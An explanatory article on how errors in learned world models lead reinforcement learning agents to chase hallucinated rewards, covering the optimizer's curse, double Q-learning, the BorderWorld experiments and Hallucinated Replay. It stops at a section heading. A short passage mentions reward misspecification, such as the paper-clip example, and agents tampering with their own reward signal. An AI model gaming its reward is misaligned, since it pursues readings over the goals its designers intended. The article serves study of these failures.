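# Hallucinated rewards: how errors in a learned world model draw agents towards goals that do not exist

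## What it means to plan inside a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the state, and often the reward, that follows an action. Such an agent can try out actions in the model, which is safer and takes fewer resources than trying them in the world. But a learned model is never perfectly accurate, and an agent that searches it for the most rewarding actions may find some that are rewarding only in the model. Hallucinated reward is value that the agent's model or estimates assign to an outcome that cannot occur or is worth less than estimated. Most of the evidence on it comes from simulated robots and small grid worlds, where researchers can check the model's predictions against the truth.

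### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action. A robot with a camera rarely sees the full state and has to infer it from what it has seen so far. This inference is another source of error, but the case where the agent sees the full state is enough for most of the arguments.

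A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy that makes the discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total reward the agent expects from that state onwards under its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total it expects if it takes action a first.

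The agent has to learn these values. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives a simple rule for doing so. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose V(s) is 2, and a step that pays nothing leads to a state with an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9 the target is 9, and with η = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.7. Q-learning, a close variant, does the same for actions, and assumes that the agent will take the best-looking action a′ at the next state:

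Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Both rules bootstrap: they update the value of one state from the estimated value of a later one. The alternative is to wait until the end of the episode and use the actual total reward, which Murphy describes as noisier and often much less efficient. But bootstrapping carries any error in V(s′) into V(s). This is usually temporary if the agent has just visited s′, because it can return and correct the estimate, but if a model generated s′, the agent may be unable to go there.

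### Two uses for a model

Agents learn a model mainly to reduce how much real experience they need. DQN, a game-playing agent with no world model, needs 200 million samples to learn its games (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020, *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*). Imagined experience requires only computation. In one standard demonstration, a Q-learning agent in a maze of 47 squares took about 25 episodes to get close to the best route without planning, but only three when it made 50 imagined updates after every real step. The model in that maze contained no errors, though, because it was a table of what had really happened.

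Larger worlds do not fit in a table, so the model has to generalise from the cases it has seen. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of a world model back to a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. They write that in reinforcement learning, "world model" often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Hallucinated reward requires only a model in this narrow sense, though elsewhere people use the term for general-purpose simulators, including some video generators.

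In decision-time planning, an agent uses its model each time it has to act. Starting from the current state, it imagines several sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards along each, usually adds the estimated value of the final state, and takes the first action of the best sequence. It then repeats the process from the state it reaches. The agent produces each imagined sequence, called a rollout, by feeding the model's predictions back into the model. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names two well-known examples: MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play without access to the rules of its games, and PlaNet, which plans from camera images.

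The agent can also use the model between actions, to train a policy or a value function on imagined data. This is called background planning, and the classic design for it is Dyna. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) describes Dyna as a single process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned model of the world. After each real step, a Dyna agent makes a Q-learning update and adds the step to the model's training data. It then picks a state from memory, chooses an action, gets a next state and a reward from the model, and applies the same Q-learning update as if the step were real. Dreamer, a more recent family of agents, trains its policy on many imagined rollouts.

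Errors last longer in background planning, where a policy trains on imagined data. A decision-time planner queries the model at every step, so a repair to the model takes effect at the next decision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems become unsafe, points out that a policy trained on imagined data may never query the model again once it is in use, and may still carry the biases of its imagined experience.

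### The phantom doorway

Picture a robot at a fork in a corridor. It has taken one of the routes many times, and that route is worth 5. On the other side its model predicts a doorway, and behind the doorway a room worth 10. The doorway is in fact a wall. The errand is short, so γ can be 1, and the agent scores the doorway like this:

Q̂(fork, doorway) = r̂ + γV̂(ŝ′)

The hats mark predictions and estimates. If the right-hand side comes to 10, the robot gives up a real 5 to drive into a wall. Any of the three quantities on the right could have produced that 10.

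The error may be in the predicted reward, r̂. The model can correctly predict that the robot will end up with its bumper against the wall and still assign that outcome a reward of 10, perhaps because every door-coloured surface in the training data had a reward behind it.

Alternatively, the predicted next state, ŝ′, is wrong because the model moves the robot through the wall. The room may exist and be worth 10 to a robot that enters from the other side. In that case, the reward predictor and the value estimate are both correct, and the only error is the prediction that this action leads to the room. A room that this robot cannot reach from the fork is a hallucinated state, just as a room that exists nowhere is.

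The remaining possibility is the value estimate, V̂. Suppose the model predicts no reward for the step but places the robot half inside the plaster. No robot has ever been in that state, so experience has never corrected its estimated value. Aminmansour and colleagues call the values of such states "essentially arbitrary" because they depend on the estimator's starting values and on how it generalises from visited states. The estimate might be 0, which would do no harm, but it might also be 10, which could draw the robot towards that state. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023) raises the same worry about decision-time planning, noting that a learned value function may not be well defined on the states a model predicts.

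These errors often occur together, because when a model invents a state, the value function usually has to estimate its value. Many model errors do no damage. If the model had predicted a broom cupboard worth 1 behind the wall, the robot would still have taken its usual route. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to plan with. Wang and colleagues call errors "decision-critical" if they change a safety-relevant choice, such as which plan ranks first, and they want researchers to measure those errors.

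The faulty quantity is also harder to find in a modern system than in the example. MuZero, for instance, predicts only what it uses for planning and does not reconstruct what the agent would see. Its "next state" is a list of numbers, so an engineer cannot find the error by looking at a picture of a doorway.

Two better-known failures resemble this one. When a designer specifies the wrong reward, the agent collects real reward for doing the wrong thing, as in Murphy's example of a system that turns the world into a paper clip factory because its reward counts only paper clips. An agent that tampers with its own reward signal also gets high readings, whereas the robot at the wall gets no reward at all.

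### Doubt, and whether more data would remove it

So far the model has made a definite prediction about the doorway. Suppose instead that it gives the robot a 50% chance of getting through, and that a failed attempt ends the errand with no reward. The attempt is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as the known route. But that 50% could reflect two quite different situations.

In one situation, the door is real and its latch sticks at random on half of all pushes. The robot could record a thousand pushes and still not know how the next one will go. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world itself. In the other, the training data do not cover this stretch of corridor. There is either a door or a wall there, and the robot could find out which by looking. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in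 *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, connect the growing importance of the distinction to practical uses of machine learning and their safety requirements.

The distinction matters because it determines whether the robot gains anything by looking first. If the doubt is epistemic, the robot can look, then go through the door if there is one (10) or take the usual route if there isn't (5). That plan is worth 7.5 on average, before subtracting any penalty for looking. If the doubt is about the latch, looking first doesn't help, and the value stays at 5.

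If the model instead predicts the doorway with full confidence, the plan scores 10, looking first seems pointless, and the rest of the system gets no warning. With a usable measure of epistemic uncertainty, the designer can have the robot look first, ask a person, lower the plan's score or keep to the route it has already tested. A common measure is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data. These options all have drawbacks. For example, a robot that lowers the score of every plan with an unfamiliar door will also miss doors that are real.

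The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than the example suggests. Someone who took the latch apart might be able to predict when it sticks, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent doubts about whether the two can be cleanly separated in high-capacity models, where missing knowledge and randomness often interact. A rough separation may still be enough for planning, since the robot only needs to know whether looking would help.

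The robot can only look if it can still gather data. In online learning, the agent acts in the world while it learns, which has some tendency to correct errors like the phantom doorway. The robot heads for the false reward of 10 and hits the wall, which gives the model a counterexample. Aminmansour and colleagues accept that this may happen in a simple world, but think it unreasonable to expect it to remove every error in a complex one. This kind of correction also requires a collision, which is tolerable for a slow robot in a corridor but much less so for a car.

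In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy from a fixed dataset, such as the logs of an earlier controller, and cannot test it in the world during training. If the policy relies on an error in the model, the resulting failure won't appear until the policy is in use.

### Where the terms come from

Researchers have given this family of failures several names, which refer to different parts of it. Model bias, the loosest term, means systematic error in the learned model, whatever the agent then does with it. Wang and colleagues list it with incomplete data and unsuitable objectives among the causes of unsafe behaviour that don't require an attacker.

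Compounding error occurs when small mistakes grow over the length of a rollout, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a 50-step rollout has about a 61% chance of containing no mistakes. Aminmansour and colleagues credit Erin Talvitie's papers of 2014 and 2017 with showing that the last predictions in a rollout can bear little resemblance to any plausible future. Talvitie's remedy, "Hallucinated Replay", trained the model on its own imperfect predictions and introduced the word "hallucinated" to this literature. Zidan and colleagues still count compounding error among the field's persistent challenges.

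Model exploitation involves the optimiser as well as the model's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) attributes the term to work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. The term describes an agent that trains under an imperfect model and discovers behaviour that does well in simulation and badly in reality. The paper's formal definition is based on how policies rank in the model and in the world. Even in a short rollout, one wrongly predicted step through a wall is enough if the search finds it.

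The phrase "hallucinated value" is more recent. *Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) defined hallucinated states as states that the model generates but that do not exist in the environment. It proposed that updating the values of real states towards the values of hallucinated states misleads the policy. The later version, which Aminmansour and colleagues published in a journal in 2024, also applies "hallucinated" to the values of real states that the agent has rarely visited.

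Since then, the term "hallucination" has spread to models that generate images and video. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses it for any output that is "fluent and visually plausible, yet decoupled from reality", and warns that a mistake in an early stage, such as encoding an image, grows as later stages build on it. Hallucination in this sense need not involve reward. A generated street with one lamp-post too many is a hallucination, but it misleads an agent about reward only if the extra lamp-post changes the estimated value of a plan.

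## Why picking the best-looking plan favours overestimated ones

The robot at the fork compared two routes, and one error in the wrong place was enough to send it into a wall. Most planners compare hundreds or thousands of imagined plans. They will overestimate some and underestimate others, and an overestimated plan is more likely to rank first. The chosen plan's estimate is therefore too high on average, even if the errors across all the plans average out to zero.

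Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about studies a company might commission before deciding how to develop an oil field. Reinforcement learning researchers more often call the effect maximisation bias. It applies to any search over imperfect scores, including those of a learned reward model. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a closely related effect in auctions, the winner's curse, in which the lowest bidder for a contract has very likely underestimated the cost of the work.

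### The average of the highest estimate

Let v(i) be the true value of plan i and v̂(i) its estimate. The estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero, so that over many repetitions v̂(i) would average out at v(i). Let w be the plan with the highest estimate, and b the plan that is really the best. Whatever the errors turn out to be,

v̂(w) ≥ v̂(b)

because w came first. The right-hand side averages v(b), since b's estimate is unbiased like all the others. So

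E[max v̂(i)] ≥ max v(i)

where E means the average over the errors. The winner can't be worth more than v(b), so its estimate exceeds its own true value by at least as much. The two sides are equal only if the errors never put another plan ahead of b.

The effect is easiest to see when every plan is worth exactly 0. Suppose the errors in the estimates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan then looks worth about 1.54 on average if there are 10 plans, 2.51 if there are 100, and 3.24 if there are 1,000, but the planner gets 0 whichever plan it picks.

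The average winning estimate grows slowly with the number of plans. For n plans with errors like these, it can't exceed √(2 ln n). But the number of plans can grow very fast. *QSIM* (2026) uses a bound of this type for teams of agents, where each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions, and finds that the bound grows with the square root of the number of agents. It also grows with the square root of plan length, because each extra step multiplies the number of plans. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are almost 10 million ten-step plans, and the bound is about 5.7.

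Real plans usually won't reach it, because many of them share steps and therefore errors. Smith and Winkler give a simple example with two equally good options, each of whose estimates is equally likely to be high or low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is high, and an option with a high estimate gets chosen. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears. Overrating a stretch of corridor common to every route doesn't change which route the robot chooses, because only errors that differ between plans affect the choice.

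The bias also shrinks when the best plan is well ahead. Smith and Winkler's correction of 2007 gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and standard normal errors. If the true values are equal, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If neighbouring values are 1 apart, the excess is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time, and at 3 apart the excess is only 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time. (The original paper had put the excess at 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

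### How much the planner should expect

Plans usually do differ in value, so a high estimate partly reflects a high true value. Suppose 100 plans have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each estimate adds an independent standard normal error. The estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of the winning estimate, and the chosen plan is actually worth about 1.77.

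The chosen plan is still a good one, even though it delivers only half its estimated value. A plan picked at random would deliver 0 on average, and a planner with perfect estimates would get 2.51.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, a belief about how good plans generally are. If the prior has a mean of 0, and both true values and errors are normal, the corrected estimate is

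k × v̂(i), where k = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

Here σᵥ is the standard deviation of the true values and σₑ is that of the errors. Both are 1 in this example, so k is 0.5. A Bayesian therefore halves the winning estimate and predicts a true value of about 1.77, which matches the average true value of the winning plan. The prediction needs no further correction for the plan having won, because it is already the average true value of plans with that estimate, whether or not they come first.

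This works only if the Bayesian knows how large the errors are. A Bayesian who thinks σₑ is 0.5 will calculate k as 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, expect about 2.84, and be disappointed by more than 1.

| Believed standard deviation of the errors | Multiplier k | Expected from the winner | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (takes the estimate at face value) | 1.0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.84 | 1.77 |
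| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 1.77 |

The search covers the same 100 plans and picks the same winner in every row. Only the planner's belief about its own errors changes, so the disappointment comes from overconfidence, not from searching as such. The top row shows a planner that treats its model's predictions as exact. Overestimating σᵥ has the same effect as underestimating σₑ, because k depends only on their ratio.

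That ratio is hard to estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, accepts that the Bayesian correction removes the curse, but asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. This is especially hard to answer for a world model, because the correction depends on how large the model's errors are in situations where there is little or no data.

### Why the noisiest options win

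So far we have assumed that errors are the same size for every plan. In a learned model, errors tend to be larger where there is little training data, and this changes both which plan the agent picks and how good that plan looks.

Suppose the robot's model correctly values its usual route at 5. The model also estimates the values of ten unfamiliar routes, each really worth 3, with independent normal errors that average zero. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, an unfamiliar route almost never looks better than the usual one. At a standard deviation of 1, at least one of the ten does about 21% of the time, and at 2, about 82% of the time. The robot then gives up a route worth 5 for one worth 3. The true values are the same in all three cases, so the robot chooses unfamiliar routes more often only because the model's estimates of them are less accurate.

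The underestimates don't cancel this out. If two routes are each worth 3, and one looks worth −1 while the other looks worth 7, the errors are equally large but the robot takes the overestimated route.

Plans with noisier estimates can be chosen over better ones even if the noisier plans are no worse on average. Take 100 plans again, with true values drawn from a standard normal distribution. Fifty are familiar, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other fifty are unfamiliar, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. An unfamiliar plan has the highest estimate about 99% of the time. Its estimated value is about 5.0, but its true value is about 1.0. The familiar plan with the highest estimate has an estimated value of only 2.5 but a true value of 2.0.

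*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result about hiring and college admissions. In its model, two groups of candidates have the same distribution of true quality, but the selector's estimates are noisier for one group. Whenever the selector takes fewer than half of the candidates, picking the highest estimates over-represents the noisier group. Requiring equal selection rates for the two groups raises the average quality of those selected. A planner that picks one plan out of thousands is selecting far fewer than half of its candidates.

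The Bayesian correction deals with this too, if the planner has correct beliefs about the size of its errors. It multiplies the familiar estimates by 0.8 and the unfamiliar ones by 0.2, and a familiar plan usually wins. But a planner that believes all its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 multiplies every estimate by 0.8, so the order stays the same and the unfamiliar plan still wins. A planner that is overconfident about unfamiliar plans will keep favouring the ones its model predicts least accurately.

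### When the curse does no harm

If all the errors have the same spread, and the planner has no reason to expect some plans to be better than others, the correction shrinks every estimate in the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. A planner that only has to pick one of the 100 plans therefore loses nothing by skipping the correction. *The optimizer's curse* explains that the curse in its title "is not that the optimizer is making bad decisions" but that a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic.

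The size of the estimate matters once the planner has an alternative outside the ranking. In the example with equal errors, suppose the planner could instead take a guaranteed 2.5. The winning plan looks worth 3.55 on average but is actually worth 1.77, so taking it is usually a mistake. The Bayesian who believes σₑ is 0.5 expects 2.84 on average, and so usually makes the same mistake. An agent faces this kind of choice whenever it decides whether a plan justifies a risk, or whether to stop and ask somebody.

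*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, shows that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate a winner's value or to choose well.

### Maximisation inside Q-learning

Q-learning takes a maximum at every update. Its target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and if the estimates Q(s′, a′) contain errors, the highest of them is too high on average. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were concerned with errors that arise when a neural network or similar method generalises from visited states to others. They assumed that each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε. If all n actions at the next state are equally good, the maximum is too high on average by

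ε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

and the update multiplies this by γ. With five actions the excess is two thirds of ε. It can never exceed ε, because these errors have a hard limit, which normal errors lack.

Equal actions are the worst case here as well. Thrun and Schwartz expected a robot moving in small steps to come close to it, since many slightly different movements lead to about equally good places. They expected much less bias in board games, where there are often only a few good moves. They also calculated that on a route of 60 steps, with five actions at each and a reward of 1 at the goal, Q-learning should be expected to fail under their worst-case assumptions unless the error in the estimates, ε, is below about 0.009. In their simulated robot task, one type of network often produced values that were too high by 10 or more, although no state could be worth more than 1. A single maximum can't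 produce an error that large, but bootstrapping carries each inflated value into further updates.

Randomness in the rewards has the same effect. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed this with roulette. The agent can place any of 170 bets of $1, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or it can walk away, which ends the game and pays $0. Walking away is the best policy. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The errors are almost identical across the bets, so they barely affect how the bets rank against each other. But the value of walking away is correct, because it involves no maximum over later actions. Every bet therefore looks better than walking away, and the agent keeps betting.

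In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derives a tighter upper bound for underestimates than for overestimates, because taking the maximum can amplify positive errors. Lee adds that this difference between the bounds need not show up in every run.

### Double estimators

Van Hasselt's solution splits the data at random into two parts, A and B, and estimates every action's value from each. It chooses the action that looks best according to A, then uses B's estimate of that action's value. B's errors are independent of A's, so they don't influence the choice, and B's estimate of the chosen action is unbiased. In the example where all plans are worth 0, B's estimate averages 0 however many plans there are.

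Double Q-learning applies this to the update. The agent keeps two value functions, and when it updates the first it uses

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a\*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

where a\* is the action with the highest Q_A at s′. It picks at random which function to update at each step, and the two swap roles. At the roulette table, the bets' estimated values came down to realistic levels much sooner than with Q-learning.

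Van Hasselt describes the method as "not a full solution", because it can underestimate values instead. In the example with 100 plans and equal errors, an independent second estimate of the winner averages 1.77, which matches what the winner delivers. But Q-learning needs the value of the best available action, and the best of the 100 plans is worth 2.51. The double estimator is too low whenever A sometimes picks the wrong action. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes a later method by Ren and colleagues that adds another value estimate to counter this underestimation and to remove wrong solutions that double Q-learning can otherwise settle on.

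A second estimate doesn't improve the first choice either. With fifty familiar and fifty unfamiliar plans, a planner using A still picks an unfamiliar one about 99% of the time. B then gives an unbiased estimate of about 1.0 for that plan, which is useful if the planner can still change its choice, but it has already rejected the familiar plan worth 2.0.

Independence is also hard to achieve with neural networks. Double DQN, a widely used adaptation, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second estimator. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared Double DQN with versions that learn two value functions, across 57 Atari games. Double DQN overestimated the most. Two separate networks mostly underestimated, while two value functions that shared most of one network's layers overestimated only slightly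 less than Double DQN. This suggests that shared layers keep the two functions' errors correlated, although the comparison isn't like for like, as the paper notes. Both new versions scored better overall than Double DQN.

Even separate data don't help if the model makes the same mistake on both halves. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct a case with no noise and unlimited data in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. The outcome of a treatment rises steadily with the dose until just before the maximum dose, then falls to zero. The analyst fits a straight line. If the fall begins at 99% of the maximum dose, the line's typical error is only about 6% of the peak outcome, so it looks like an excellent model. But an analyst who picks the dose with the highest prediction will choose the maximum, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak and the true outcome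 is 0. A second line, fitted to fresh data, gives the same prediction.

The same problem appeared in a more realistic simulation of assigning refugees to cities where, by design, no assignment could raise employment above the level of random assignment. A standard method, which used a model both to choose and to evaluate the assignments, produced estimated gains of around 60%.

The phantom doorway could easily be an error of this type. Two models trained on separate halves of the robot's logs may both have learned to classify door-coloured surfaces as doors. If so, the second model would confirm the first one's mistaken estimate of 10.

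## How the value of states that do not exist reaches states that do

The phantom doorway makes the robot take one wrong turn at the fork. But an agent that bootstraps also uses the fork's value to update the states before it, so the corridor leading to the fork starts to look valuable too. A single hallucinated 10 can therefore change the agent's behaviour far from the model's error.

Dyna speeds this up because it makes Q-learning updates from imagined steps as well as real ones. An imagined step moves Q(s, a) towards r̂ + γ max Q(ŝ′, a′), where both the reward r̂ and the next state ŝ′ come from the model. The value used for ŝ′ is probably reasonable if the agent has visited that state often, but if it has never been there, the value is only a starting value or an extrapolation. After the update, Q(s, a) doesn't show whether its value came from experience or from the model.

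Jafferjee and colleagues proposed in 2020 that this is a common reason for Dyna agents to fail. Aminmansour and colleagues word the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis as the claim that planning impedes learning when it updates the values of real states towards those of simulated states. Taken literally, this is too broad, because the same updates make Dyna fast when the model is accurate. The hypothesis makes more sense as a claim about imperfect models, which sometimes generate states whose values the agent has never corrected through experience.

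### BorderWorld

Aminmansour and colleagues designed BorderWorld to test the hypothesis. It is a 42 by 42 grid in which the agent moves north, east, south or west. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the centre and 0 for everything else. A border that the agent can't enter runs around the edge.

The agent's model is perfect except for one planted flaw. It predicts that a move towards the border takes the agent into the border. A neural network could easily make this mistake by itself, because moving west lowers the agent's x-coordinate by one almost everywhere, and the network may well generalise that to the squares beside the border.

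The researchers also set all starting values to 1, the highest possible value in this world. Experience lowers inflated values in squares the agent can visit, but the agent never experiences the border squares.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is beside the western border, 20 moves from the goal. The best real route is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. The imagined move west gives no reward but leads to a border square with a value of 1, so its target is 0.9. The target for the same move is 0.81 one square further from the border and 0.73 two squares further. These false values increase towards the border, so they lead the agent to the wall.

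Hitting the wall does little to correct the error. If the agent stays where it is after the collision, the target of the real update is 0.9 times the already inflated value of its current square. The next imagined update then pulls the estimate back towards 0.9. With one imagined update for every real one, and a small learning rate, the value of moving west settles at v = ½(0.9v) + ½(0.9), or about 0.82. That is still six times the value of walking to the goal. The agent could remove the error at its source with real experience of the border square, which it can't get, or by correcting the model, which was fixed in this experiment.

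The experiment compared several planning methods, each over 30 runs and with its best settings. Heatmaps of each square's highest action value after 100,000 steps show high values just inside the border for three of the methods. No real reward is available there, so those values must have come from planning. The agents moved towards the border instead of the goal, and their learning curves flattened after a small early rise.

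### Four ways to plan

The planning methods differ in the direction the model predicts and the number of steps each update covers. A forward model predicts what follows a state and action, while a backward model predicts what could have come before. A one-step update bootstraps from the next state, while a multi-step update adds up the rewards along several steps and bootstraps only from the last state.

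With a forward model and one-step updates, the agent updates a real state s₀ towards an imagined state ŝ₁, then ŝ₁ towards ŝ₂, and so on. False value reaches s₀ immediately. But the agent also updates the imagined states, and the model can predict moves back out of the border, so the border's false value gradually falls. In the heatmaps it had dropped below 1, though too late to help the agent.

A forward model with multi-step updates is worse in this respect, because the agent only ever changes the value of the real state:

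Q(s₀, a₀) moves towards r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿ max Q(ŝₙ, a)

The border squares supply value but almost never receive a correction. (Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem with "edge-of-reach" states, which rollouts reach only at their last step.)

With a backward model and one-step updates, the agent first updates the value of an imagined predecessor towards that of the real state s₀. This is harmless, but running the model back another step can be harmful. Beside the border, the model can predict that the agent has just stepped out of the wall, and that before that it stepped into the wall from the square where it is now. The agent then updates the value of a real square towards that of a border square. It can avoid this by never going back more than one step, and the researchers included that version as a control.

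The remaining combination, a backward model with multi-step updates, was new. For a state n steps back, the update is

Q(ŝ₋ₙ, â) moves towards r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿ max Q(s₀, a)

However long the imagined path gets, it ends at s₀, where the agent has really been. Aminmansour and colleagues call this Multi-step Predecessor Dyna.

| Model | Update | Can a real state take its value from an imagined one? | Result in BorderWorld |
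|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | One-step | Yes | Drawn to the border |
| Forward | Multi-step | Yes | Drawn to the border |
| Backward | One-step, repeated | Yes, from the second step back | Drawn to the border |
| Backward | One-step, never repeated | No | Learned to reach the goal |
| Backward | Multi-step | No | Learned to reach the goal, with more reward |

The one-step backward methods differ only in whether the agent repeats the step, and only the version that repeats it fails, which is good evidence for the hypothesis.

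Multi-step backward planning keeps out invented values, but it can still use invented steps and rewards. Suppose the room behind the phantom doorway is real and the robot has often entered it from the other side. Starting from that room, a backward model with the same flaw can predict that the robot came from the fork, through the doorway. The update then takes a value of 10 from a real state, as the method requires, and assigns it to the doorway action. False rewards can also affect the update, because the rewards along the path still come from the model. Other designs train the agent to reject imagined states that it can't reach.

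### Three standard tasks

BorderWorld has a planted error and starting values that make the error as harmful as possible. Aminmansour and colleagues also tried the methods on three standard tasks: Cartpole (balance a pole on a moving cart), Catcher (catch falling objects) and Puddleworld (reach a goal while avoiding puddles). The models were neural networks trained on 100,000 steps of data. Because the starting weights were random, unvisited states could begin with high or low values. The results are again averages over 30 runs.

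In Catcher and Puddleworld, multi-step backward planning did best, while the three methods that can update real states towards imagined ones did worse than Q-learning without planning. Those three make the same real updates as Q-learning and then add imagined ones, so the imagined updates made them worse.

Some results did not fit the hypothesis. In Cartpole, every method except multi-step forward planning beat Q-learning, including two that should be vulnerable under the hypothesis. The researchers suggest this is because each episode starts with the pole balanced, so one-step updates near the start reinforce values that are already about right. In Puddleworld, the control that never goes back more than one step can't pick up false value from imagined states, but it still did worse than Q-learning, probably because it spread value too slowly.

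These results support the hypothesis less strongly than those from BorderWorld. Multi-step backward planning also quickly carries reward information back across many states, which would help even if the model were perfect. The control was meant to separate the two explanations, but it doesn't in Puddleworld. Hallucinated values are also hard to measure directly in tasks like these.

The researchers then let the models keep learning, updating them every 32 steps. This helped the forward methods more than the backward ones. But the methods that update towards imagined states still generally failed to beat Q-learning, even though an agent that chases false value collects the data that would expose it. Multi-step backward planning stayed ahead in Catcher and Puddleworld. In Cartpole the gap narrowed, and one-step forward planning did well, but only if the agent never fed the model's predictions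 back into the model.

Some backward methods got much worse as learning continued, possibly because the correct output of a backward model depends on the policy. If two squares both lead to a third, the more likely predecessor is the one the agent visits more often, and that changes as the agent learns.

### Training a model on its own mistakes

A designer can try to make imagined states less strange instead of changing how value spreads. One way is Talvitie's "Hallucinated Replay", which *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* demonstrates on a toy game called Mini-Golf. The agent has to hit a ball at the right moment for it to cross a pit with a sliding cover.

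The model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it. The patch is slightly too small to show whether the ball is about to bounce off a wall, so a stray black pixel sometimes appears. No real image contains such a pixel, so nothing in the model's training data informs its predictions from there. More stray pixels follow, and the picture soon becomes meaningless.

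Hallucinated Replay takes a step from the agent's real history, replaces part of the input with the model's own sample, and keeps the real next image as the target. The model still produces the stray pixel, but it learns to remove it at the next step. Agents whose models had trained only on real images did no better than chance, while those using Hallucinated Replay played almost perfectly. Yet the models trained with Hallucinated Replay were no more accurate on real data, and one version was much less accurate. When the patch was large enough to allow a perfect model, the method had no benefit and slowed learning a little.

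The method also assumes that the world is deterministic. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows why with the example of a coin that is flipped once and then left alone. Suppose the real coin lands heads and a perfect model samples tails. The model then correctly predicts that the coin will stay tails, but the training target is heads, so the method penalises the model for a correct prediction.

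Even a model that recovers from its errors will pass through some impossible states, and the agent has to assign them a reward. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this in a simple shooting game. Each shot gives a reward of -1, and a hit gives 10 or 20, depending on where the bullet lands. The model's patches are again too small, so it produces misshapen explosions. A reward function that follows the game's rules exactly recognizes only proper explosions, so it gives no reward for the hit. Firing then appears only to lose reward, and planning fails even with Hallucinated Replay.

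No amount of real data can determine the value of a misshapen explosion, because it never occurs in the real game. Talvitie solves this by running the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and training the reward predictor to give each imagined screen the reward the game gave at that step. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents planning with a perfect model.

### Why false low values last longer

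The misshapen explosions cause the model to miss a real reward rather than predict a false one. Such errors are harder for an agent to correct by acting.

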